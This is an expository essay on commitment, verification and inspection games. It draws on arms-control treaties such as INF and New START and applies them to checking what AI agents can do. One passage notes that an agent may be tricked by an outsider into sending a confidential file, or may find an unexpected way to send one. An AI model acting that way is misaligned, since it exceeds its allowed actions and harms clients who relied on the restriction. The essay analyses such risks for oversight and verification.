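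New goals make safe improvements possible in more games, because the parliaments can set the delegates' payoffs to create a match even when the game doesn't already contain one. But the other side has to believe that the delegate has the new goal. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* argues that this seems to require a high degree of transparency into how the delegate makes decisions, which looks unattainable when the delegate is a person. It may be easier with software. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tries a related idea on language-model agents. The agent is given an additional goal, the surrogate goal, and responds to threats against it just as it would to threats against what its owner really values. A threat that is carried out then does less damage. This too works only if whoever is making the threats finds the new goal credible.

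To verify disarmament, an observer needs to know only what a player can do or did, not what it wants. The commitments in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* are all ex post verifiable, meaning that others can detect a breach by observing how the game was played.

Token games, which the same paper studies, also have this property. The players keep all their actions but agree to settle the matter by playing a substitute game first. In the paper's example, two countries dispute a seaway, and each privately writes "navy" or "announcement" on a slip. They reveal the slips together and carry out the plan they agreed on for that combination. If both wrote "navy", they toss a coin between a real naval clash and joint control, so each has an expected payoff of −4 instead of −10. The other combinations also give each country at least its original payoff, and the substitute game has the same structure as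 the original.

A computer can quickly decide whether a game allows an improvement of this kind, provided the plans can include coin tosses. Such plans have a weakness, because after a bad toss two countries have to fight a battle that neither wants, and they might well call it off. If they could foresee that, writing "navy" would become less risky, and the new game's structure would no longer match the original's.

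Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend token games by letting players also commit to payments. They tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player, and token games with payments did substantially better than earlier methods. They did not test disarmament. Isomorphism improvements through disarmament would almost never occur in such games, because random payoffs rarely match as exactly as an isomorphism requires.

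### Where the guarantee runs out

The guarantee depends on the two assumptions. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that dropping dominated actions becomes implausible when players meet repeatedly or can make further commitments. Among Pilisuk and colleagues' students, for example, disarming was always the worse choice within a single play, yet many pairs ended up disarming almost completely. Two states that had similarly learned to leave their armies at home and yield would already be getting 3 each. Banning the armies would not obviously help them, and might unsettle the arrangement and leave one of them with 2.5.

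The assumption about structure also has difficulties. Schelling argued that people often coordinate using labels and context, which a payoff table leaves out. For example, a government might be able to back down before an army without losing face, but not before a diplomat. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that such context should count as part of the game's description. This protects the assumption, but it means fewer real games have the same structure.

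The match also has to be exact. If two unarmed states that both pressed got 0.1 instead of 0, the lemma would no longer apply, although the states would probably behave much the same. Real payoffs are rough estimates, so a real disarmament could satisfy the condition only approximately. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, suggest a looser assumption for some games with two actions per player: if every change in the payoffs favours a certain action, players who would have chosen it before will still choose it. But this covers only games in which both players prefer the same equilibrium, so it does not cover the border dispute.

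Players may also turn down a change that is safe in this sense, because safety is judged against how they would have played by default, and a player might have a third option that it likes better. If Row could visibly bind itself before any talks began to pressing, Column's best reply would be to yield, and Row would get 4. Disarmament can never give Row more than that and may give it less. But Column may also bind itself to pressing, and then both players press.

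DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, gives other reasons a player might refuse such a scheme. A player may fear that the other side will demand more once failure is less harmful, whether or not that side joins the scheme. The players may also favour different safe improvements, which replaces the old bargaining problem with a new one.

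Players that can read each other's code have a partial answer to these worries. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* summarises a result by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé. Each player submits a program that bargains as it would have anyway, but also proposes a set of less harmful outcomes to fall back on if bargaining fails. If the sets overlap, the players take an outcome from the overlap. With suitably designed sets, each player does at least as well as in the efficient outcome it likes least. This is a weak guarantee, since in a dispute over territory that outcome could mean conceding everything, but it is still better than a ruinous war. The result requires that the players commit simultaneously, that every commitment be fully credible, and that players not expect to be punished for taking part.

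"Safe" also means safe for the players and for nobody else. Suppose that two shops use AI agents to set their prices. Each agent can charge $10 or $6, supplying the goods costs nothing, and 100 customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal:

| | Shop B charges $10 | Shop B charges $6 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop A charges $10 | $500, $500 | $0, $600 |
| Shop A charges $6 | $600, $0 | $300, $300 |

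Charging $6 dominates, so both shops charge it and earn $300 each. If both remove the lower price from their agents' options, they earn $500 each. This is a simple improvement, as safe for the shops as removing Defect was for the prisoners, but it is also price-fixing, and every customer pays $4 more. A cartel and a disarmament treaty are mathematically alike here because the customers are not players and the table doesn't include their payoffs.

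The 2025 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer makes the choice explicit by defining a safe improvement relative to the preferences of whoever chooses the game. A regulator that counted the customers' losses would not call the shops' agreement an improvement. Schemes designed to help the players can also put outsiders at risk. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose one in which the players sell an investor a security that pays out when the players' joint result is poor. The players are sure to gain from the sale, but the investor is making an ordinary bet and may lose.

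Finally, the guarantee holds only if the players actually remove the actions. If Row secretly keeps its army while Column disbands, Row gets 5, more than it could get from honest disarmament, and Column gets −5, which is worse than war. For the same reason, the two states must disband their armies at the same time. They cannot take turns removing whole actions, and neither can the players of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. A breach would be ex post verifiable, since Column would see Row's army invade, but by then Column would have no army to stop it.

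## Why must others see that the action is gone, and how sure must they be?

Giving up an action helps a player only by changing how others respond, and they cannot respond to a removal they don't know about. In Schelling's game with Top and Bottom, Row gains three points by visibly destroying Top, because Column then switches from Left to Right. If Row destroys Top in secret, Column still plays Left, because it expects Row to answer with Top, which would earn Column 5. Row can then only play Bottom and gets 0, instead of the 2 it would have got by keeping Top.

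Column doesn't need to be certain that Top is gone. Suppose it believes Top is gone with probability *q*. Playing Right earns Column 2, because Row responds with Bottom whether or not it still has Top. Playing Left earns Column 1 if Top is gone and 5 if it isn't, so Left's expected payoff is 5 − 4*q*. Column therefore prefers Right only if *q* is above 3/4.

Less certainty is needed in the prisoner's dilemma with the extra action Painful. Row announces that it has removed Defect, and Column must decide whether to do the same. If Column removes Defect, it gets 3 when the announcement is true and 0 when it is false. If it refuses, it gets 0.5 when the announcement is true and 1 when it is false. Column therefore does better on average by disarming if the probability that the announcement is true is above 2/7, or about 29%.

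A client who is told "Our agent cannot send email outside your company" may need far more confidence. Suppose the client gains 1 from giving the agent confidential files if the claim is true and loses 20 if it is false. The client should then hand over the files only if it is at least 20/21 (about 95%) sure the claim is true.

The other party also needs a reason to be confident that the action is gone, because a player can gain more by pretending to remove an action than by removing it, as Row does in the game with Painful.

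### Observing a commitment with a small error

Perfect observation is rare, and economists have argued over how much a small error matters. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of committing first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example by computer. It has these payoffs, with the leader's number first:

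| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader does better with C whatever the follower does, and the follower wants to match the leader. If they choose simultaneously, both play C and each get 4. If the leader visibly gives up C, the follower plays S and the leader gets 5.

Suppose the follower sees only a signal of the leader's choice, and the signal is right 99% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will play S, it should play S even after a signal of C, because it will treat the signal as an error. But the leader can then play C without changing the follower's move and get 6, so the leader cannot be certain to play S in equilibrium. If the follower is instead certain that the leader will play C, it ignores a signal of S, and the leader may as well play C. The only equilibrium without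 randomising is therefore the one in which both play C, as if the leader had no chance to commit. The same is true even if the signal is wrong only once in a million times.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ruling out randomised strategies. With a 99% accurate signal, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader plays S 99% of the time. The follower always plays S after a signal of S, and plays S about 49% of the time after a signal of C. A signal of C is then equally likely to be a true report of C or a false report of S, so the follower is willing to randomise. The leader gets 4.99 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation.

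Turocy's calculations show that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the signal is at least 75% accurate. Playing C instead of S raises the leader's payoff by 1, but the follower's switching from S to C lowers it by 2. The leader will therefore hold to S only if playing C would make the follower at least 50 percentage points more likely to respond with C. A 75% accurate signal can just achieve this, because it indicates C 75% of the time when the leader plays C and 25% of the time when the leader plays S.

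Experiments favour van Damme and Hurkens. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students play a similar game with real money. Numbered chips drawn from an urn determined whether the follower got a true or a false signal of the leader's choice. With 1% noise, 13 of 20 leaders played S in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Followers mostly took the signal at face value, answering only 16 of 212 S signals with C.

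A small cost of observing an action may weaken commitment as much as a small error in observing it. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower must pay even a little to observe the leader's action, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if it could not observe at all. If the follower is sure what it would see, it has no reason to pay to look, and the leader then has no reason to keep the commitment. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational. Still, a client that trusts its operator may well stop paying for audits.

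These models treat errors as random, but an operator that wants to deceive a client can try to cause them. A test that is right for 99% of honest operators may be much less accurate for one that has prepared for it. The 75% figure is therefore a guide only if the signal stays that accurate when an operator is trying to deceive the client.

### Commitment through a delegate

Players often commit by sending someone else, such as a lawyer or a sales agent, to act for them with instructions they cannot change. An AI agent is a delegate in this sense. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that if everybody knows the delegate's contract, any outcome that cannot be improved for one player without hurting another can become the only reasonable equilibrium.

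Katz (1991) argues in *Game-Playing Agents* that secret contracts, by contrast, leave the game's equilibrium outcomes unchanged under standard conditions. Koçkesen and Ok (2002) give an example in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* in which a proposer divides $6 by offering the responder either $1 or $5 and keeping the rest. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder acting alone accepts $1, so the proposer offers $1.

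Now the responder hires a delegate who earns a fee only by refusing $1 or accepting $5. If the proposer can read the contract, it offers $5. If it can see the delegate but not the contract, it may suspect that the delegate is paid for accepting any offer. Offering $1 earns the proposer $5 if the delegate accepts and nothing if the delegate refuses, while offering $5 earns it $1 under either contract. The proposer should therefore offer $5 only if it is at least 80% sure that the delegate would refuse $1.

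Koçkesen and Ok argue that a proposer who can't see a delegate's instructions should still be sure that they rule out low offers, because nobody would pay for a delegate just to accept an offer they could have accepted themselves. Proposers apparently reasoned differently in an experiment reported in *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001). Responders who used a delegate with unseen instructions ended up with a smaller share, because proposers thought the delegate was more willing to accept low offers. The argument is weaker still for AI agents. Operators deploy them to save time and money, so an agent's presence is little evidence of what its operator has forbidden it to do.

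Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, find that secret delegation can still help, depending on whether the delegate gets incentives or instructions, whether the players may meet again, and how likely others are to observe the arrangement. Katz adds that contract terms written for ordinary reasons, such as sharing risk, may also commit the delegate credibly. Similarly, a client might believe without much proof that an agent lacks a costly tool its operator had no reason to buy, but would have less reason to believe that the agent lacks email, which is cheap and useful.

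The contract must also be hard to change. Suppose the proposer offers the tough delegate $1 anyway. Refusing would now waste a dollar, so the responder and the delegate would both gain by cancelling the contract and sharing it. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, explain that if nothing obstructs such renegotiation, the contract has no strategic effect, even if everyone can read it. It can keep some effect if renegotiation is difficult, for example because one party to the contract cannot see what the opponent did and so distrusts a request for new terms. An operator usually faces no such difficulty, because it can restore an agent's tools without negotiating with anyone. Showing a client the agent's settings therefore gives limited assurance if the operator can change them a minute later.

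### Checking before play and checking afterwards

A verifier can examine what a player is able to do before relying on that player, as inspectors do when they count a state's missiles in peacetime, or it can wait and see what the player does. An ex post verifiable commitment allows the second approach. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* argues that such verifiability is close to necessary for any outside enforcement, whether by courts or through damage to a reputation.

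Punishment requires an event to respond to. For example, a judge can compare a contract that forbids outside email with an email that arrived at a competitor's address. Neither the judge nor future customers need to understand how the agent works. The operator also doesn't have to open its systems to inspection, which it might refuse for fear of exposing trade secrets.

Checking afterwards has two serious limits. First, someone has to discover the breach. If an agent sends a confidential file to a competitor, the operator may have a record of it but will be reluctant to produce it, and the competitor has good reason to keep quiet. Second, even prompt discovery may come too late. A court can order the operator to pay damages, but the competitor will still know what was in the file.

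Observing play also shows only what a player did, not what it could have done. An agent that has sent no outside email for a year may be unable to send any, or may have had no reason to, so a clean record is weak evidence for the operator's claim that it can't. A client that wants to rely on that claim from the first day has to check it in advance, though the operator has a reason not to lie if the lie could be exposed later.

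### How likely must detection be?

Game theorists study that prospect with inspection games, in which one player may break a rule and another tries to catch it. Suppose that breaking a commitment gains a player *b* if nobody detects it and costs the player *c* if somebody does, both measured against keeping the commitment. If the chance of detection is *p*, a breach is worth on average

(1 − *p*)*b* − *pc*

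This is zero or less, so that the breach doesn't pay, when

*p* ≥ *b* / (*b* + *c*)

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition, in different notation, for a state considering whether to violate an arms control treaty. If *b* is 2 and *c* is 6, the threshold is 2/8, or 25%. At that chance of detection, the expected gain from escaping and the expected loss from getting caught are both 1.5. If the penalty *c* falls to 2, the threshold rises to 50%. This matters for small operators, because a company can lose no more than it owns. If such an operator would gain 18 from a breach and bankruptcy limits its loss to 6, the threshold is 75%.

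A verifier can reach a modest threshold without checking everything. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor examines 8 of a company's 20 safeguards for personal data and notices a fault in an examined safeguard 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular fault is 8/20 × 0.8, or 32%, which is above the 25% needed to deter the company. If the auditor examined only 5 safeguards, the chance would be 20%, and the company would gain by cheating. Over three yearly audits of 8 safeguards, the chance rises to about 69%, but the fault may have caused harm by then.

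The threshold treats the chance of detection as given, but inspectors also respond to incentives. In the standard inspection game, as *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) presents it, an offender who is inspected keeps the gain but suffers a penalty. The equilibrium rate of inspection is the gain divided by the penalty, so a gain of 2 and a penalty of 8 (a net loss of 6) again give 25%. Doubling the penalty halves the inspection rate needed to deter offenders. In equilibrium, inspectors do inspect half as often, so offences become no rarer. How often people offend depends on what the inspector loses and gains by inspecting.

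*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies similar reasoning to the oversight of AI systems, calls this the "paradox of penalties". It also reports laboratory evidence that higher penalties reduce inspection, but that offenders respond to penalties more than the theory predicts. Avenhaus describes a way out, in which the inspector credibly announces in advance how strictly it will test. Full compliance can then be an equilibrium. The verifier therefore also has to commit to keep checking after it has come to trust the operator.

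### Deterrence is not protection

The 25% threshold marks the point at which a party can no longer expect to gain by cheating, but it doesn't limit the harm if someone cheats anyway. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) illustrates this difference with a model of two rival states that agree to pause the development of advanced AI. Each state gets an illustrative payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1 in an open race. A state that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, so it can't expect to gain once the chance of failure reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32%.

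At the start of the pause in Gan's model, the state that is behind would need a year to overtake the leader in secret. Monitoring that would take 31 months on average to detect an advance is enough to deter that state from trying. But if it tried anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that chance to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, and at the model's prices neither state would agree to pay for even twice as much.

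The time available for a response also shrinks. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a state that starts cheating later can catch up faster. After two years, catching up takes less than six months, and the monitoring required for deterrence has doubled. In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive for voluntary cooperation after about 19 months. The dates depend on invented payoffs and costs, but the mechanism is plausible, so an inspection schedule that is fast enough at the start of an agreement may be too slow later.

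The formula also assumes that breaches are deliberate, but some are accidents. Avenhaus mentions passengers on Munich's public transport who own a monthly ticket but forget to carry it, and reports that including them makes no significant difference to the analysis of ticket checks. Accidents matter more when a single one can reveal a client's secrets. An operator may believe it has removed an agent's access to outside email but have overlooked a second tool that can send it.

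An AI agent can also breach a commitment in ways that its operator neither intends nor fully controls. An outsider may trick the agent into sending a file, or the agent may find an unexpected way to send one while trying to complete a task. The penalty falls on the operator, who never weighed *b* against *c* for that email. The penalty can encourage the operator to take more care, but that may not be enough. Suppose deterrence works perfectly and every operator is honest, but one restriction in ten doesn't work. The client that needed to be 95% sure can then be only 90% sure, so it shouldn't share its files.

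### The case against easy commitment

Better ways of proving that an action is gone could leave some parties worse off. In Bagwell's example, the follower gets 2 if it can see the leader's commitment and 4 if it cannot, so it would rather not look. The proposer keeps $5 when the responder acts alone, but only $1 when it faces a tough delegate whose contract it can read. An operator might use the same kind of evidence to prove that its agent cannot email outsiders or that it cannot withdraw a threat.

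Two agents can also make incompatible commitments when verification takes time. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that dispute a resource. Each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of it, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done the same. The demands add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down.

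Faster verification would help with this accident, since an AI that saw the other's demand in time could settle for 40%. But it would also increase the reward for being first, which would tempt AIs to lock in demands hastily. Conditional commitments, in which each side binds itself only if the other does, are more promising. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton cite earlier research finding that such commitments between mutually transparent programs can help resolve prisoner's dilemmas.

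The danger of a commitment depends largely on which action the player gives up. An agent that cannot send outside email has one fewer way to harm its client, but giving up the ability to accept less than 60% removes a way to avoid conflict. A certification body could refuse to certify that an AI agent is unable to make concessions, but agents that can inspect each other directly would not need the certificate.

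## How have arms treaties checked that weapons were gone?

Arms treaties offer the fullest record of how to check that a rival has given something up. Between 1988 and 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in front of each other's inspectors, although each had good reason to suspect the other of cheating.

### Destroying missiles under inspection

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned Soviet and American ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. *INF Elimination Inspections* reports that the Soviet Union declared 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and that each named the sites where it would destroy them. Inspectors from each country then visited the other's bases to check these declarations. The US On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) counts 117 of these initial inspections at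 Soviet sites and 34 at American ones.

Destruction followed a fixed routine. According to *Elimination Schedules*, the owner had to give 30 days' notice and could not destroy anything until inspectors were present. Just before the work began, an inspector recorded the type and number of items. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie describes inspectors measuring a Soviet SS-20 through the open ends of its canister to confirm that it was an SS-20.

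The treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* specified what to do with each part. Crews burned or blew up the rocket stages of an American Pershing II and crushed its front section. They cut launchers away from the assembly joints, so that nobody could simply bolt the pieces back together. On an SS-20 launcher, they also cut at least 78 centimetres off the chassis behind the rear axle. Afterwards, a representative of each side signed a record of what the crews had destroyed.

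Other rules kept the owner from using the destruction of its missiles as weapons tests. The treaty let each side destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them, and the Soviet Union launched 72 SS-20s. It could not use them as targets for missile defences or collect flight data from them beyond what it needed for safety.

The schedule also kept the two sides roughly level. By the 29th month, neither could keep launchers deployed for missiles carrying more than 171 warheads in total. An SS-20 carried three, so the Soviet Union could have no more than 57 in service. Deng and Conitzer's players similarly take turns making small cuts because neither wants to be far behind if the process stops.

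Under the INF Treaty, a country could remove a missile's nuclear warhead and guidance system and keep both before sending the missile to be destroyed. Replacing the missile would take a factory, so the two countries also monitored factories. Up to 30 inspectors lived outside a Soviet plant at Votkinsk, and up to 30 more outside an American plant at Magna, Utah, checking vehicles as they left. Votkinsk also made a permitted missile, the SS-25. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains that inspectors had to make sure no banned SS-20 was hidden inside the slightly larger SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that could tell the two types apart by the neutrons they gave off while their warheads were attached.

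Inspections under the INF Treaty ran for 13 years, until 2001, but the treaty's ban had no end date. The United States later accused Russia of breaking the ban with a new cruise missile and withdrew. The treaty lapsed in August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

### Counting the weapons that remain

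The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) and its successor New START, signed in 2010, covered longer-range weapons, which both countries meant to keep in smaller numbers. Inspectors have to count weapons to check a limit, whereas finding a single weapon is enough to prove a breach of a ban. The operator's claim about email resembles a limit, because the agent can still send email inside the client's company.

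START I counted each missile as carrying the largest number of warheads its type had carried in tests, rather than counting warheads directly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) points out that this rule gave a total of more than 5,900 American warheads in July 2009, when the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200.

New START counted the warheads themselves. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* gives its main limits as 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side told the other how many warheads were on each missile, and each could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. On ten of these, inspectors could choose a missile and count its re-entry vehicles, the casings that hold the warheads. The host could cover them to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. Every missile and bomber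 also had its own identifying number, which inspectors could check against the records. By 2012, the two sides had exchanged over 2,300 notifications about their weapons, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. But the treaty did not track warheads after they were removed from missiles, so each country could keep as many as it liked in storage.

The US Air Force has eliminated B-52 bombers in different ways. According to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in nuclear history*, it cut up 365 of them under START I with a 13,000-pound steel blade dropped from a crane, then left the pieces in place for three months so that Russian satellites could photograph them. For a bomber scrapped in 2013, the crew set the severed tail at an angle and at least six feet from the body so that the cut would be visible from space, according to a caption to the U.S. Air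 Force's *The final elimination of a B-52G*.

Under New START, the Air Force kept another 41 B-52s and converted them to carry only conventional weapons. Russia complained in 2018 that the changes, which included capping bundles of wires, looked easy to undo, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Russia had a point, since the Nautilus Institute's *After New START* reports that US law now allows the government to make the surviving bombers nuclear-capable again, with the work to finish by the end of 2029.

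### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors check whether a declaration is correct, meaning that what it lists is true, and complete, meaning that it lists everything it should. To check correctness, they visit the listed sites and count what is there. Completeness is harder to check because a missing item could be anywhere. Inspectors could search any number of empty warehouses without ruling out a hidden missile, though finding one would prove the declaration incomplete. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this "asymmetric burden of proof" among the main challenges in verifying agreements on AI.

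The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has worked much better for verifying the destruction of declared weapons than for finding undeclared ones. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitored the destruction, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023. To check for undeclared weapons, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, probably because it would risk retaliation, and embarrassment if the inspectors found nothing.

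Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries helped to destroy under OPCW supervision. But its declaration was incomplete. In April 2017, after the declared weapons had been destroyed, sarin killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible.

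The INF Treaty had a similar but milder problem. In 1990, it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23 missiles, a banned type, that were not on the Soviet list. Moscow said it had handed them over before signing the treaty. Inspectors could have watched the destruction of every declared SS-23 without learning that these others existed.

Arms treaties have used several methods to reduce how much inspectors have to search. Inspectors can watch a point that every new weapon has to pass, like the gate at Votkinsk. Permitted weapons can also be numbered. Any missile without a valid number is then a violation wherever somebody sees it, so a cheating country has to hide it from everyone permanently. Inspectors can also check whether quantities add up. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before any inspector had seen them. The International Atomic Energy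 Agency (IAEA) had to work out from old operating records how much enriched uranium the country had produced and compare that with what was left, which was harder than watching the dismantling would have been. It found no sign that any uranium was missing, which is about as much as such a check can establish.

### How much cheating does a verifier have to catch?

No treaty could be verified if a verifier had to catch every breach. At the Senate's 1988 hearings on the INF Treaty, Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, offered a more practical standard. He said verification is effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation early enough for the United States to respond and keep the other side from benefiting.

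New START's inspections make more sense by this standard. Suppose a state has 200 missiles and inspectors check ten of them at random each year. If the state secretly puts extra warheads on two missiles, the chance that a year's inspections catch it is only about 10%. If it adds them to 50, the chance is about 94%. The inspections are therefore likely to miss mainly small breaches, and a few extra warheads hardly matter to a state that already faces more than a thousand.

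Nitze's standard is harder to meet for an AI agent that handles secrets, because a single leaked file can be a significant breach that no response will undo. For other restrictions, such as a cap on what an agent can spend, a verifier could reasonably accept some undetected breaches, as verifiers did under New START.

### Assurance and secrecy

Inspections also reveal information unrelated to compliance, which Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* is the main obstacle to arms control. A state has to show enough to convince its rival that it is complying, but what it shows may help the rival attack it. If no level of access provides enough assurance without revealing too much, the two sides will keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in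 the Cold War.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union in early 1963 over a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. They asked for seven visits a year. The Soviets offered three, partly because inspectors could also use the visits to spy. The talks had other problems too, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year still allowed underground tests.

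Neither number came from a calculation. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that science can narrow the range of reasonable answers, but politicians decide how much doubt to accept. For example, a state could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban stressed that this was possible, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be. Both had a point, and physics could not determine which risk to take.

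New START's covers hide a warhead's design but still let inspectors count warheads. They would not help an inspector tell whether an object due for dismantling is a real warhead or a dummy. An ordinary neutron image would show that, but it would also reveal the design. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a way to compare the object with a warhead already accepted as genuine, without showing the inspector an image of either.

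The host secretly loads each detector with the negative of the genuine warhead's image. If 300 neutrons pass through the warhead at some point, the host loads the detector there with a count of 700. Neutrons then pass through the object being inspected. If it matches the genuine warhead, every detector ends at about 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about the design from the flat result. If it doesn't match, some totals will be wrong.

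The host might cheat by loading the detectors to suit a dummy. To prevent this, the host must prepare two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the genuine warhead and which on the object being inspected. If the host has prepared one set for the warhead and the other for a dummy, the inspector has a 50% chance of swapping them and exposing the fraud. The chance of the fraud going undetected through five rounds is about 3%.

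The method has since worked in the laboratory on arrangements of metal cubes. It requires one warhead that everybody accepts as genuine, since two identical dummies would also match. It can only test a claim about an object that the host has put in front of the inspector, so it cannot reveal undeclared warheads.

### After New START

The American and Russian inspections described here have all ended. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. In September 2025, it proposed that both countries keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, but the United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. In November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no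 arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration is a promise in the weakest sense, because it leaves each country able to do everything it could do before and gives inspectors nothing to check.

Strong verification has always been unusual. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues reviewed 128 arms control treaties and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. They counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues gave 31 agreements scores out of 100 for the strength of their checks. START I, New START and the INF Treaty scored highest, at 53 to 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored about 19, although germs can be as deadly as missiles.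 The scores depend on weights that the researchers chose, but the gap is wide. The researchers attribute it largely to politics, since Washington and Moscow were equally able to demand strict checks of each other.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says a return to the old kind of treaty is unlikely now that there are three major nuclear powers instead of two.

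### What carries over to software

The missile treaties worked in large part because they limited physical objects. A missile is in one place at a time, a cut launcher stays cut, and building a new one takes months and a factory that satellites can see. Software has none of these properties. An operator can quickly restore a deleted email tool from a backup, even if an inspector watched the deletion. Numbering the permitted copies also helps less than numbering missiles did, because anyone who copies a program can copy its number too. Deleting a tool is much more like capping the wires on a B-52, which can be reversed, than like cutting the plane into five pieces.

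Fujimoto and Benz point out that treaty inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check, such as a neutron count. They find no comparable measurement of what an AI system might do. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence that all experts in the field would accept.

The National Institute for Public Policy argues that counting and capping suits weapons but not AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology. This is a serious objection to treaties that would limit AI as a whole. It is weaker against a claim about one function of one agent, which is closer to a claim about one type of missile.

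The sequence of steps in the treaties also works for AI agents. An operator can declare what its agent is able to do, let the verifier check the declaration, remove the ability it has promised to give up while the verifier watches, and then accept checks for as long as the promise lasts. These continuing checks matter more than they did for missiles because software can be restored so quickly. Watching a gate may also work for agents, since an outgoing email has to pass through a mail server.

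The conflict between assurance and secrecy also arises in AI agreements, and Daley argues that AI could make it worse. Daley considers a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs in advance, with monitors using AI to check records of how each side uses its chips. Better analysis would catch more cheating, but it would also extract more secrets from the same data, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. A state would also have to worry about what future systems could learn from records it hands over today. It might therefore release less, which would leave more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement at home could use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would expose more secrets, so better monitoring could make a deal harder to reach.

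The mechanism is plausible, though Daley cites no agreement that failed because monitoring had improved. It should also be weaker for narrower claims, since a client who wants to know whether an agent can email outsiders doesn't need to see how the operator trained its model. But a full audit of the agent could expose trade secrets or other clients' data, and the operator has to consider what the client's own AI tools might infer from them. Daley's main remedy is to design checks that separate the answer from other information, and to let the inspected party see what the inspectors collected and kept. The warhead protocol does this for one narrow question. Daley mentions recent work that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but notes that it doesn't show the same could be done for a whole agreement with a hostile state.

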